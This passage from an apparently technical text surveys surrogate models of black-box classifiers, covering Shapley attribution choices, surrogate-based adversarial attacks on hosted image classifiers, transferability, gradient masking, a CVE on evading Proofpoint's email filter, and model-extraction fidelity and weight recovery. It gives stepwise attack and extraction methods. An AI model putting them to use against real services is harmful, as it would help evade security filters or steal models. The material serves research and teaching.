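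Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that Janzing and colleagues, and separately Sundararajan and Najmi, object to conditional values because they credit features that the model never uses. In their own example, a linear model predicts deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received credit when they included it in the conditional calculation, although it wasn't one of the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between conditional and spliced values depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of Shapley value, and the spliced ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster than the conditional ranking. This had to happen, because in a linear model a feature's spliced Shapley value is exactly the change that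 this step produces. In a more informative second experiment, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a sparse linear model. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the spliced values did, because the model had often picked one gene from a correlated group and dropped the others.

Other papers do not fully side with either conditional or spliced values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both, since conditional values require a further model of how the features depend on one another, and splicing tests the black box outside its training data. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) defends some tests of that kind, arguing that regulators may want to know how a deployed model treats hypothetical cases, including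 unrealistic ones. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the model's contribution from the effect of dependence between features. In the two-feature example, one could report 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ as the black box's contribution, then a shift of 0.15 from $x_1$ to $x_2$ for the correlation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting attributions, recommends spliced values for debugging and conditional values for measuring predictive importance.

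A masked surrogate trained on real inputs gives the conditional version. An analyst who wants the spliced version can query the black box on spliced inputs and train FastSHAP's explaining network on the outputs, as Jethani and colleagues did successfully with data from a bank's marketing campaign. The rejected applicant probably needs the spliced version. If the forest uses income but not postcode, a perfect masked surrogate may still attribute part of her score to her postcode, even though moving house would not change that score. The conditional version is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the lender's rejections are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods.

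## Attacks on hosted image classifiers through a surrogate

An attacker wants an input that the black box gets wrong, and can test a candidate by submitting it. She doesn't need to know how much income and postcode each contributed to the output. Papernot and colleagues used surrogates to attack classifiers hosted by three companies. To build the surrogates, they used only hard labels and did not rely on any knowledge of the underlying models.

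### Growing a training set from 100 images

A surrogate needs thousands of labelled images, but an attacker may have only a few, and each query may cost money or attract attention. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 or 150 images of digits and generated the rest through Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every pixel. Each round of augmentation has five steps.

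1. Send every new image to the black box and record its label.
2. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the images labelled so far.
3. For each image, take the surrogate's derivatives for the class that the black box named, and keep only their signs.
4. Make a new image by moving every pixel up or down by a small amount $\lambda$, according to its sign.
5. Add the new images to the old ones and start the next round.

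If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, $F$ the surrogate, $J_F$ its Jacobian and $\tilde O(x)$ the black box's label for $x$, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1}=\big\{x+\lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big):x\in S_\rho\big\}\cup S_\rho .$$

Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ was usually 0.1. Suppose the black box labels an image "3" and one pixel has a brightness of 0.4. In the new image, that pixel becomes 0.5 if brightening it raises the surrogate's probability for "3", and 0.3 if brightening it lowers that probability. This is meant to concentrate queries along directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, because the surrogate needs more examples there to match the black box's boundaries.

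Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become $100\times2^6=6{,}400$ after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed-size random sample from a list of any length. They doubled the set in each of the first three rounds, then made new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each later round. Ten rounds then take $100\times2^3+400\times7=3{,}600$ queries.

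They also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ every three rounds, which raised a network surrogate's agreement with another network after nine rounds from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suggest this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels outside the allowed range, where the program has to clip them. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that a positive $\lambda$ raises the surrogate's probability for the label the image already has, so it tends to move images deeper into their class, whereas a negative $\lambda$ moves them towards the boundary. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 82.90%.

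### Three hosted digit classifiers

MetaMind ran an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later had a classifier that was 94.97% accurate. They attacked it with two surrogates. One started from 150 MNIST test images, and the other from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates classified 81.20% and 67.00% of the remaining test digits correctly. With the fast gradient sign step at $\epsilon=0.3$, their transfer rates were 84.24% and 78.72%.

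The 81.20% is the surrogate's accuracy against the true digit labels, not its fidelity to MetaMind's classifier. If that classifier was right about 95% of the time on these images too, the two models must have agreed on between 76% and 86% of them. The count of 6,400 queries fits the trackpad digits, since a set starting at 150 images would grow to 9,600 in six rounds.

For classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, they tried a neural network and a logistic regression as surrogates. The logistic regression computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class and applies a softmax. The transfer rates, again at $\epsilon=0.3$, were:

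| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic | Google, network | Google, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation later showed that its service trained a logistic regression, so the surrogate that did best at 800 queries happened to be the same type of model. Google didn't disclose its method.

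All three were digit classifiers that Papernot and colleagues had trained on a public dataset, through their own accounts, to attack. The companies hosted the models and hid their workings, but no customer depended on them. The rates also include images that the classifiers got wrong without any attack, about 8% of the test set for Amazon and Google. The perturbation, 0.3, is nearly a third of the brightness range. People can still read the digits, but the change is easy to see, and the transfer rate depends heavily on its size. Against a classifier on the researchers' own machine, one surrogate had a transfer rate of 22.35% at $\epsilon=0.25$ and 85.22% at $\epsilon=0.5$.

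### Fidelity and transfer

Papernot and colleagues ran a second attack on a network they had trained to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Two of their three surrogates shared an architecture, but one started from 1,000 images and reached an accuracy of 71.42%, while the other started from 500 and reached 60.12%. At $\epsilon=0.3$, all three surrogates had transfer rates between 64.24% and 69.03%, and the least accurate one transferred at least as well as the others. They conclude that a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate are not strongly correlated.

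Their own digit results do show a correlation of 0.88 between surrogate accuracy and transfer rate, but most of it comes from differences in design. They trained nine surrogate architectures against one black box and measured transfer at $\epsilon=0.4$. The three surrogates without convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had the lowest accuracies (69% to 71%) and the lowest transfer rates (43% to 54%). A fourth copied the black box's architecture and did best on both measures. The remaining five had accuracies from 75% to 79% and transfer rates from 61% to 66%, with no clear relation between the two. A suitable type of network probably matters more than a few points of accuracy.

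The choice of training images can also affect transfer while barely changing accuracy. When Papernot and colleagues tripled $\lambda$ to 0.3, the surrogate's accuracy changed by no more than 3%, but its transfer rate at $\epsilon=0.25$ fell from 22.35% to 10.82%.

The decision tree was the easiest of the five classifiers to attack, even though a network surrogate matched its labels least often. With the basic procedure, that surrogate matched 62.75% of the tree's labels, compared with 78% to 82% for a network, a logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. Adding both refinements lowered the tree's figure to 48.62%, and a logistic surrogate matched only 38.44% of its labels. The attack results come from a separate experiment, in which Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each type on the same 50,000 labelled digits and tried each model's adversarial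 images on the others. The tree misclassified 87.42% of the images made with the logistic regression, which had not been trained to imitate it.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a likely reason that attacks transfer to random forests, based on forests that distinguish 8s from 9s. In one tree, a node checked whether a particular pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, enough to change the tree's answer. When a pixel is nearly always black in one class and white in the other, the threshold often lies close to one of the extremes. An attack that changes almost every pixel a little will therefore cross a threshold on most paths through a tree, whether or not the surrogate has identified the pixels that the tree uses.

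They also attacked classifiers that detect malicious Android apps from 5,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add at most 30 features to each app, and the forests were much more robust there because so few changes seldom affect every tree. A high transfer rate against a decision tree that classifies digits is therefore poor evidence that the surrogate's attributions are right.

### When the true gradient is worse

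One defence is adversarial training, in which the defender adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Papernot and colleagues trained digit networks on their own machine in this way, making fresh adversarial images after every batch, and then attacked each network twice. One attack used the defended network's own gradient and the other used a surrogate's. The share of adversarial images that the defended network misclassified was:

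| $\epsilon$ in training | $\epsilon$ in the attack | Own gradient | Surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the surrogate's gradient works better than the network's own. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. Training with small changes made the network's gradient less useful for finding misclassified inputs near the training images, but it didn't eliminate those inputs. The surrogate hadn't undergone this training, so its gradient still pointed towards them. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence that shrinks a network's gradients around its training data, failed in the same way.

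A surrogate can be good for attacks because its gradient differs from the black box's, so a high transfer rate doesn't show that the two gradients match, which matters when the surrogate is used for explanation.

The third row shows the opposite failure. The surrogate misclassified 93.55% of these adversarial images, while the defended network misclassified only 1.31%. An auditor who ran the attack only on the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the defended network is vulnerable to it.

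The defence didn't help on Google's service. Papernot and colleagues added adversarial images to the training data and had the service train a new classifier. It still misclassified 94.2% of the adversarial images made with a new surrogate after three rounds of augmentation, and all of them after six. They suspect that Google's model was too simple to learn the defence. The service also didn't let them generate fresh adversarial images during training, which they had done on their own machine.

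### Measuring how far two gradients agree

Papernot and colleagues could compare the black box's gradient with the surrogates' for the networks on their own machine. The fast gradient sign step uses only the gradient's signs, so they counted, for each pixel, how often both models' gradients were positive on the same image. If the signs were independent, the share of images where both were positive would equal the product of each model's share of positive gradients. They summed the squared departures from independence into a chi-square score, which was 596 for random signs and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the nine surrogates.

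The scores rule out independence, but they make the match look closer than it was, because with 10,000 images even a weak relation gives a huge score. If each sign is positive half the time and all pixels agree equally well, a score of 61,403 means that the signs match on about 59% of images, compared with 50% by chance. The scores also do not rank the surrogates by transfer. The surrogate with the highest transfer rate, 75.74%, has the lowest score, and one with a rate of 61.17% has the highest. The location of the agreement is more informative, since the signs agreed most in the centre of the image, where the digit is. Agreement also increased over the rounds of training.

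Demontis and colleagues derived a measure that relates more directly to the attack. Let $g$ be the gradient of the black box's loss at some input and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. An attacker takes a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of $\hat g$. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the black box's loss rises by

$$\epsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\,R,\qquad R=\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

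$R$, called the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the true gradient $g$ would raise the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$, so $R$ is the fraction of that increase she gets by using the surrogate's gradient instead. The size of $g$ depends only on the black box, which helps explain why one surrogate can have very different transfer rates against different targets. An attacker may do well with poor alignment if the black box's output is very sensitive to its input, and badly with good alignment if it isn't.

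Demontis and colleagues tested the alignment measure on linear and nonlinear classifiers that distinguish 8s from 9s. The models used to create the attacks weren't surrogates in the strict sense, because each was trained on its own 5,900 correctly labelled images without querying the target. Alignment correlated significantly with how much damage an attack did compared with one created from the target's own gradient. On average, simpler, more heavily regularised models produced more damaging attacks, even with a fifth of the training data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to stability, because a simple model's loss changes less when it is retrained on a different sample, while an attack created on a complex model can exploit a weakness that no other model shares.

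An attacker can't compute $R$ for a real black box because she lacks its gradient, although she could estimate that gradient with more queries. For a forest, $g$ is zero almost everywhere, so $R$ is undefined. Thresholds near the extremes, rather than this formula, therefore explain attacks on forests.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Gradients align far less on photographs than on small, simple images of digits. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five well-known networks from 2014 and 2015 that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. The comparison used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, which means the gradients were almost perpendicular. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer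 to adversarial changes lining up with a model's weights, but Liu and colleagues conclude that this explanation doesn't hold for ImageNet networks.

The attacks transferred even though the networks had learned from ordinary labels rather than from one another's outputs. When images were altered to defeat one network, the other four misclassified between 61% and 95% of them.

Although small, a cosine of 0.02 between the networks' gradients is several times larger than chance would produce. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space of that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.0026$. Liu and colleagues also confirmed that random noise has a much weaker effect than their adversarial changes. Noise of about the same overall size left the five networks with accuracies of 67% to 86%.

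Larger changes to an image compensate for a poor direction. When the typical change per pixel value was between 1.2 and 1.6, on a scale of 0 to 255, a network misclassified all of the images made with its own gradient, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. The high transfer rates came only with changes of about 23.

The shape of the decision boundaries also seems to help the attacker. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along one network's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it, then mapped the label that each of five networks gave to every combination of the two changes. All five kept the correct label only in a small central region, and the outlines of these regions lined up well. Each region was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction, even on the side where moving against the gradient should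 make the correct label more secure. They attribute this to curvature, since the gradient changes direction over a large step. An attacker can therefore succeed by moving in a direction that initially favors the correct label, which the linear formula can't capture. The map covers only one photograph, so it illustrates how boundary shape could help an attacker but doesn't establish that it does.

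### Any wrong class or a chosen one

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any misclassification counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. When Liu and colleagues altered the same 100 images towards chosen classes, the network they used to make the alterations assigned the chosen class every time, but the other four networks each did so for at most 4% of the images.

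An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct class's region, which had a similar outline in each network. A targeted attack has to move it into a chosen one of the 999 other regions, and the locations of those regions differ much more between networks. In the maps of the anemone fish image, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. Even when an untargeted change made two networks misclassify the same image, they gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases.

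Liu and colleagues improved targeted transfer by attacking several networks together. If network $i$ gives the chosen class $y^\star$ the probability $q^{(i)}_{y^\star}(x^\star)$ for the altered image $x^\star$, they minimised

$$-\log\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\,q^{(i)}_{y^\star}(x^\star)\Big),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are equal and sum to 1. They attacked four networks and tested the result on the fifth, which gave the chosen class for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network they held out. Untargeted attacks on four networks defeated the fifth at least 94% of the time, with smaller changes than before. A change that works on four networks is less likely to exploit a peculiarity of any one of them.

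Liu and colleagues then sent altered images to Clarifai, a company that sold image classification. Unlike the classifiers at MetaMind, Amazon and Google, Clarifai's was a commercial product that the attackers hadn't trained. They knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. When they used a single network to alter images towards a chosen class, 57% of the images received labels irrelevant to the original picture, and 2% received labels close to the chosen class. With an ensemble of four networks, the shares were 76% and 18%. For example, Clarifai labelled a photograph of a dogsled, altered towards "rose hip", as "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". Liu and colleagues judged by eye which labels were close enough, so the 18% is a rough figure.

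### One direction or every weight

An attack can tolerate more error in a surrogate's gradient than an explanation can, because it needs only one direction that leads across the boundary, not the right weight on every feature. Suppose a linear black box takes 784 pixels and gives them weights of equal size, and a surrogate gets 59% of the signs right, the level of agreement estimated above for digits. The fast gradient sign step then moves 463 pixels the right way and 321 the wrong way, for a net effect of 142 pixels, or 18% of what the correct signs would achieve. Random signs would typically leave a net effect of only 28 pixels, as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. The attacker can make up the shortfall with a step five and a half times as long, if the pixel range allows it. The same gradient could not serve as an explanation, because it gives 321 of the 784 pixels the wrong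 sign.

The same holds for the constructed example with two correlated features, in which the black box uses only $x_1$ but the surrogate's gradient is split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. At the input (1, 1), the attacker changes the black box's answer by lowering both features by slightly more than 1. With the correct gradient, she would have had to lower $x_1$ by the same amount. The surrogate's mistake therefore doesn't make the attack harder when the limit applies to each feature separately, as in the fast gradient sign step. If the limit applies to the total length of the change, she needs a change 1.41 times as long as with the correct gradient.

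The best surrogate for an attack may even be worse than others for explanation. Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to regularise strongly, for instance with weight decay, but in the constructed example, stronger weight decay moved more of the credit to the irrelevant feature. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports that attacks from a network transferred better after it was fine-tuned to match another model's outputs. Fine-tuning also made the network's loss gradients smaller on clean, noisy and adversarial images, which the paper links to the smoothing effect of soft labels. Smaller gradients don't hinder an attacker, who chooses the step size, but they would change an analyst's estimate of each feature's importance.

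Mistakes are also easier to notice in an attack than in an explanation. An attacker can check whether the attack worked with one query, by sending the altered image to the classifier. If it fails, she can use a larger step or try another image. An explanation takes many more queries to check, because one changed label doesn't show which of the altered pixels mattered.

A surrogate's explanations can still be useful when its gradients align poorly with the black box's at the level of pixels. In the digit experiments, the gradients' signs agreed best where the digit was, so a coarse statement about which part of an image mattered may hold for both models even when a statement about individual pixels doesn't. A surrogate trained on the black box's own outputs should also align better than the independently trained networks that Liu and colleagues compared, though the low cosines between those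 networks show that sharing a task guarantees little alignment.

### A copied email filter

A vulnerability in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter for business email, let attackers use a surrogate both to explain the filter's scores and to evade it. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, versions up to September 2019 put the scores in email headers. An attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the scoring model, study the copy to learn what affected the score, and write malicious emails that scored well. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the underlying record, links to Proofpoint's security advisories.

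Scores reveal more than the hard labels that Papernot and colleagues used. The official description has no details of the copy's design, so the copy may not have been a differentiable surrogate. The description also omits how many malicious emails got past the filter. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a low severity of 3.7 out of 10. The attacker's insights into the filter didn't have to be accurate for every word, because the score in the header of each email that arrived also showed her whether her last change had helped.

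## How closely an image classifier can be imitated

Training on more queries reduces the disagreement between a surrogate and the original classifier but has not eliminated it. The digit surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on a few thousand queries matched fewer than 90% of the black box's labels. Later experiments used much larger networks and up to 1.3 million queries, and their surrogates still disagreed with the originals on a noticeable share of images.

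### Copying the mistakes

A surrogate used to explain a black-box classifier needs to copy its mistakes as well as its correct answers. If the black box labels a ladle as a spoon, the surrogate should too. Someone who steals a classifier to avoid paying for one only needs the copy to be accurate. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy from fidelity, which is agreement with the original model, and measures both.

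Jagielski and colleagues' largest target was a network with 193 million parameters that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram images. It classified 84.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a surrogate that got every photograph right would have a fidelity of only 84.2%. They sent ImageNet's training photographs to the target, recorded its probabilities and trained a 200-layer network on them. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on ImageNet's own labels, without querying the black box.

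| Training images | Source of the labels | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | ImageNet | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 130,000 | Black box | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| 1.3 million | ImageNet | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| 1.3 million | Black box | 94.26% | 96.24% |

Top-5 figures count a match when the target class is among the five most probable, so agreement on the single most probable class was presumably lower. With 1.3 million queries, fidelity was only 1.13 points higher than for the network that had never seen the black box's outputs. Most of the agreement arose because both networks had learned to classify photographs. An analyst who reports a fidelity of 96% should therefore also report the fidelity of a network trained on ordinary labels.

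With the same number of queries, a surrogate imitates the classifier more closely if it also trains on images that the analyst doesn't send to the classifier. Jagielski and colleagues tried this with MixMatch, a method that trains the surrogate partly on its own guessed labels for unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch raised fidelity from 53.6% to 88.8% with 250 queries and from 87.4% to 94.0% with 4,000.

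To see what keeps fidelity below 100%, Jagielski and colleagues then assumed an attacker who had the black box's exact training data and settings. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, fidelity was 93.4%. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, and runs that differ in these choices produce different functions. When the researchers fixed both choices, the only remaining differences between runs came from slight irregularities in graphics processors, but fidelity rose no higher than 93.7%. With neither choice fixed, fidelity fell to 67.1% on adversarial images and 60.2% on random pixels.

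Jagielski and colleagues regard this as an inherent limit of learned copies, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity for an attacker who has the full training data and settings. But that figure comes from one dataset and one way of training. In another experiment on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues report a fidelity of 95% before any special measures.

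The disagreements also occur mainly on unusual images. By some measures of typicality, nearly all of 90 trained copies gave the same labels to the more typical half of the test set. Average fidelity may therefore overstate how well the surrogate matches the classifier on unusual images, which are the ones people most want explained.

### Too little data, wrong data or failed training

Random choices make two surrogates start out different, and they stay different even though training on the original's outputs should bring them together. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They mostly trained surrogates with the same architecture as the original network, which the distillation literature calls the teacher. Such a surrogate could be a perfect copy, because it could have the same weights as the teacher.

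On an easy task, a surrogate agreed with a small digit-recognition network on over 99% of test images. The network had been trained on 200 images, and the surrogate on the network's outputs for hundreds of thousands of handwritten characters. On harder tasks, agreement was lower, at 85.5% for 50-layer networks on ImageNet and about 77% for 20-layer networks on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. Stanton and colleagues also trained control surrogates to imitate a different network. These often agreed with the first network nearly as well as its own surrogate did, so even 77% or 85.5% overstates how much imitation took place.

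The experiments tested three explanations for the surrogate's imperfect agreement with its teacher, starting with too little training data. The teacher was an average of five 56-layer networks, and the surrogate trained on the CIFAR-100 images and altered copies of them. Blending pairs of images worked best, giving 86% agreement on test images, compared with 84.5% for flips and crops. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers reduced agreement.

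Both of those figures depend on the temperature, $\tau$, which divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes small probabilities count for more in the loss. An analyst who sees only probabilities can get the same effect by raising each to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. At $\tau=4$, the output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) becomes roughly (0.53, 0.30, 0.17), and the surrogate has to learn that the second class was more plausible than the third. Raising the temperature helped more than most of the extra images did, so Stanton and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle.

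The choice of training images may also limit fidelity. Surrogates are often trained on the teacher's own training images, on which the teacher is unusually confident. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in two, trained teachers on one half, and trained surrogates on either half or on both. Surrogates trained on the half the teacher had not seen had higher fidelity but lower accuracy. The highest agreement with the teacher was still only about 85%.

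The remaining explanation was failed optimisation, which Stanton and colleagues tested by measuring agreement on the images used to train the surrogate. Agreement fell to 60% when several heavy image alterations were combined. A 20-layer surrogate trained with only flips and crops reached 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. They then started the surrogate part of the way from random weights to the teacher's weights. At a quarter of the way, training still settled on a poor solution. At three eighths, it suddenly reached the teacher's solution and agreement came close to 100%, showing that a good copy exists but training from random weights doesn't find it.

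They conclude that optimisation is a root cause, but their results suggest it isn't the only one. With only flips and crops as augmentation, the 56-layer surrogates matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images but still disagreed with them on about 15% of test images. Optimisation had succeeded for these surrogates, but the teacher outputs they learned from didn't determine how they should classify other images, just as the labels in the constructed example didn't determine the gradient.

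An average of several networks was easier to imitate than a single network. On ImageNet, agreement rose from 85.5% with one teacher to 88.4% with an average of five, perhaps because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. This is mildly encouraging for imitating random forests, which are also averages. However, a forest's output still changes in jumps, and Stanton and colleagues didn't test any forests.

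### Recovering the weights directly

For small networks, Jagielski and colleagues found a way to copy the original without relying on training. It works on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose logit for a class has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)+c .$$

Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. Between boundaries, $f$ is linear, and its gradient is the sum of $a_iw_i$ over the units that are on. Crossing the boundary of unit $i$ therefore changes the gradient by $a_iw_i$, and an attacker can measure that change with queries.

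1. Query the network along a straight line through the input space. The output consists of straight segments, and each corner marks the point where one unit switches on or off. When only one corner lies between two points, the slopes at both ends determine where it is, and one more query confirms it.
2. At each corner, measure how much the slope changes in the direction of each feature. This gives the relative sizes of the unit's input weights.
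3. Find the relative signs by moving two features at once.
4. Query inputs at which only this unit can be on, to learn which side of its boundary is the active one.
5. Solve a set of linear equations for the output weights.

Suppose one unit contributes $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-4x_2+1)$. At its corner, the slope changes by $5\times2=10$ along $x_1$ and by $5\times4=20$ along $x_2$, so the second weight is twice the size of the first. If both features increase equally, the slope changes by $5\times|2-4|=10$. Weights with the same sign would have given 30, so these have opposite signs. The attacker can't find the weights' absolute scale but doesn't need it, because $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2+0.5)$ is the same function.

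On digit networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the recovered copies matched the originals on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters and about 1.2 million queries, they differed on two images. For networks of 400,000 parameters, training part of the copy to correct small errors kept fidelity at 99.31%, and every adversarial image made with the corrected copies also fooled the original. The gradients also match, except for small numerical errors and thin strips where a boundary is slightly out of place. This match isn't guaranteed for surrogates trained only on outputs, but it holds here because the gradients of the copy and the original are sums of the same products $a_iw_i$.

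The attacker needs the raw logits to double precision (about 16 digits), and the network must have fewer hidden units than input features. In deeper networks, a corner could belong to any layer, and errors in the first layer grow in the next. Jagielski and colleagues prove that even some shallow networks take an impractical number of queries to copy. For example, a network with nine hidden units can output zero everywhere except in a small box defined by three features. If each feature takes 256 values, as a pixel does, finding the box can take $256^3$ queries, or nearly 17 million, and each additional feature multiplies the number by 256.

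The method fails on a tree ensemble because a forest's output is flat on both sides of every threshold, so the change of slope is zero for every feature. An attacker could instead look for jumps in the output. Jagielski and colleagues list an earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues that reconstructs a single decision tree by tracing its paths. This is much harder in a forest, because the size of a jump at an income of £32,500 depends on which branch the applicant's other features lead to in each tree. Even a successful attack would only give the analyst another forest, which would still lack useful gradients.

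### Penalising differences in the gradient

If matching outputs leaves the gradient undetermined, one could train the surrogate to match the gradient too. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, add a second term to the loss. For a surrogate $s$ and an original $f$, a simple version is

$$\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(s(x_n),f(x_n)\big)+\alpha\,\big\lVert\nabla s(x_n)-\nabla f(x_n)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

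where $\ell$ is the usual loss on outputs and $\alpha$ is the weight on the gradient term. Each training input then carries more information. Pinning down a cubic curve, for instance, takes its values at four points, but only two points if one also knows the slopes.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the gradient term on seven standard test functions, and it reduced the error on six, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was a very bumpy function, whose slopes at a few points poorly predict the slopes in between. They also trained small networks to imitate larger ones that played Atari games, and the gradient term made the imitations closer, especially when training data were scarce. They extended Hornik's theorem about approximating derivatives to ReLU networks. They also proved that whatever values and gradients are prescribed at a finite set of training inputs, some ReLU network fits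 them. So even with the gradient term, zero training loss guarantees nothing about the gradient at other inputs.

Sobolev training requires $\nabla f$, which a black box doesn't supply. It suits problems where derivatives are available, and *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) cites examples from airfoil design and models of how materials deform. In preliminary tests, Jagielski and colleagues found that gradient matching raised fidelity on Fashion-MNIST from 95% to 96.5%, but they note that it requires more access than they allowed their attacker.

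An analyst could estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one feature slightly, querying the classifier again and dividing the change in output by the size of the step. For an input with 1,000 features, this takes 1,001 queries, one for the original input and one for each feature. Changing each feature both up and down gives a better estimate but takes 2,001 queries. A training set of 10,000 inputs would need 10 or 20 million queries, compared with 10,000 for ordinary training. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a single gradient takes 150,529 queries, more than Jagielski and colleagues used in their entire smaller ImageNet attack.

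There is a cheaper version. To save computation, Czarnecki and colleagues compare the two gradients only along a random direction, redrawn during training. With finite differences, one direction per input needs just one extra query, or 20,000 queries for the 10,000 inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, show that one can get a similar effect without computing any gradient of the original. Add small random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of an input, and ask the surrogate to match the original on the noisy input. If the difference between the two models is roughly linear over that distance, the average squared error is

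$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-s(x+\xi))^2\big]\approx\big(f(x)-s(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2\big\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla s(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. This leaves the ordinary loss plus the gradient penalty, with $\sigma^2$ in place of $\alpha$. Srinivas and Fleuret derived this for neural networks whose gradients they had, but computing the left-hand side requires only the network's outputs, so an analyst can apply it to a hosted network that returns probabilities.

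Neither shortcut reveals the whole gradient at an input. One noisy query tests the slope in only one direction, but if the input has 1,000 features, the gradient has 1,000 unknown components. The surrogate has to estimate them by combining queries in different directions at different inputs, which works only if the gradient changes slowly from one input to the next.

For a forest, the gradient penalty would hurt because it would train the surrogate to be as flat as the forest is between jumps. The noise formula doesn't apply either, since it assumes a smooth original. Noisy queries may still help locate the nearest jumps, but then they are just additional training data.

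### Whether the explanations survive

A surrogate trained only on a teacher's outputs does learn some of the teacher's way of classifying. Ojha, Li and Lee, cited in *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), found that a surrogate's heat maps resemble the teacher's more than an independently trained network's do. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured how much carries over, using two teachers that gave deliberately different explanations.

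Both teachers were 50-layer networks that recognised objects in photographs. Earlier training had shaped the first teacher's explanations to fall inside the box that people had drawn around each object, and the second teacher's to cover as much of the same area as the box as possible. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained 18-layer surrogates on each teacher's outputs. They trained other surrogates with an extra term in the loss,

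$$\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(E_{\text{teacher}}(x),E_{\text{surrogate}}(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $E$ is the explanation of the class that the teacher predicts and the cosine is 1 when two explanations have the same pattern.

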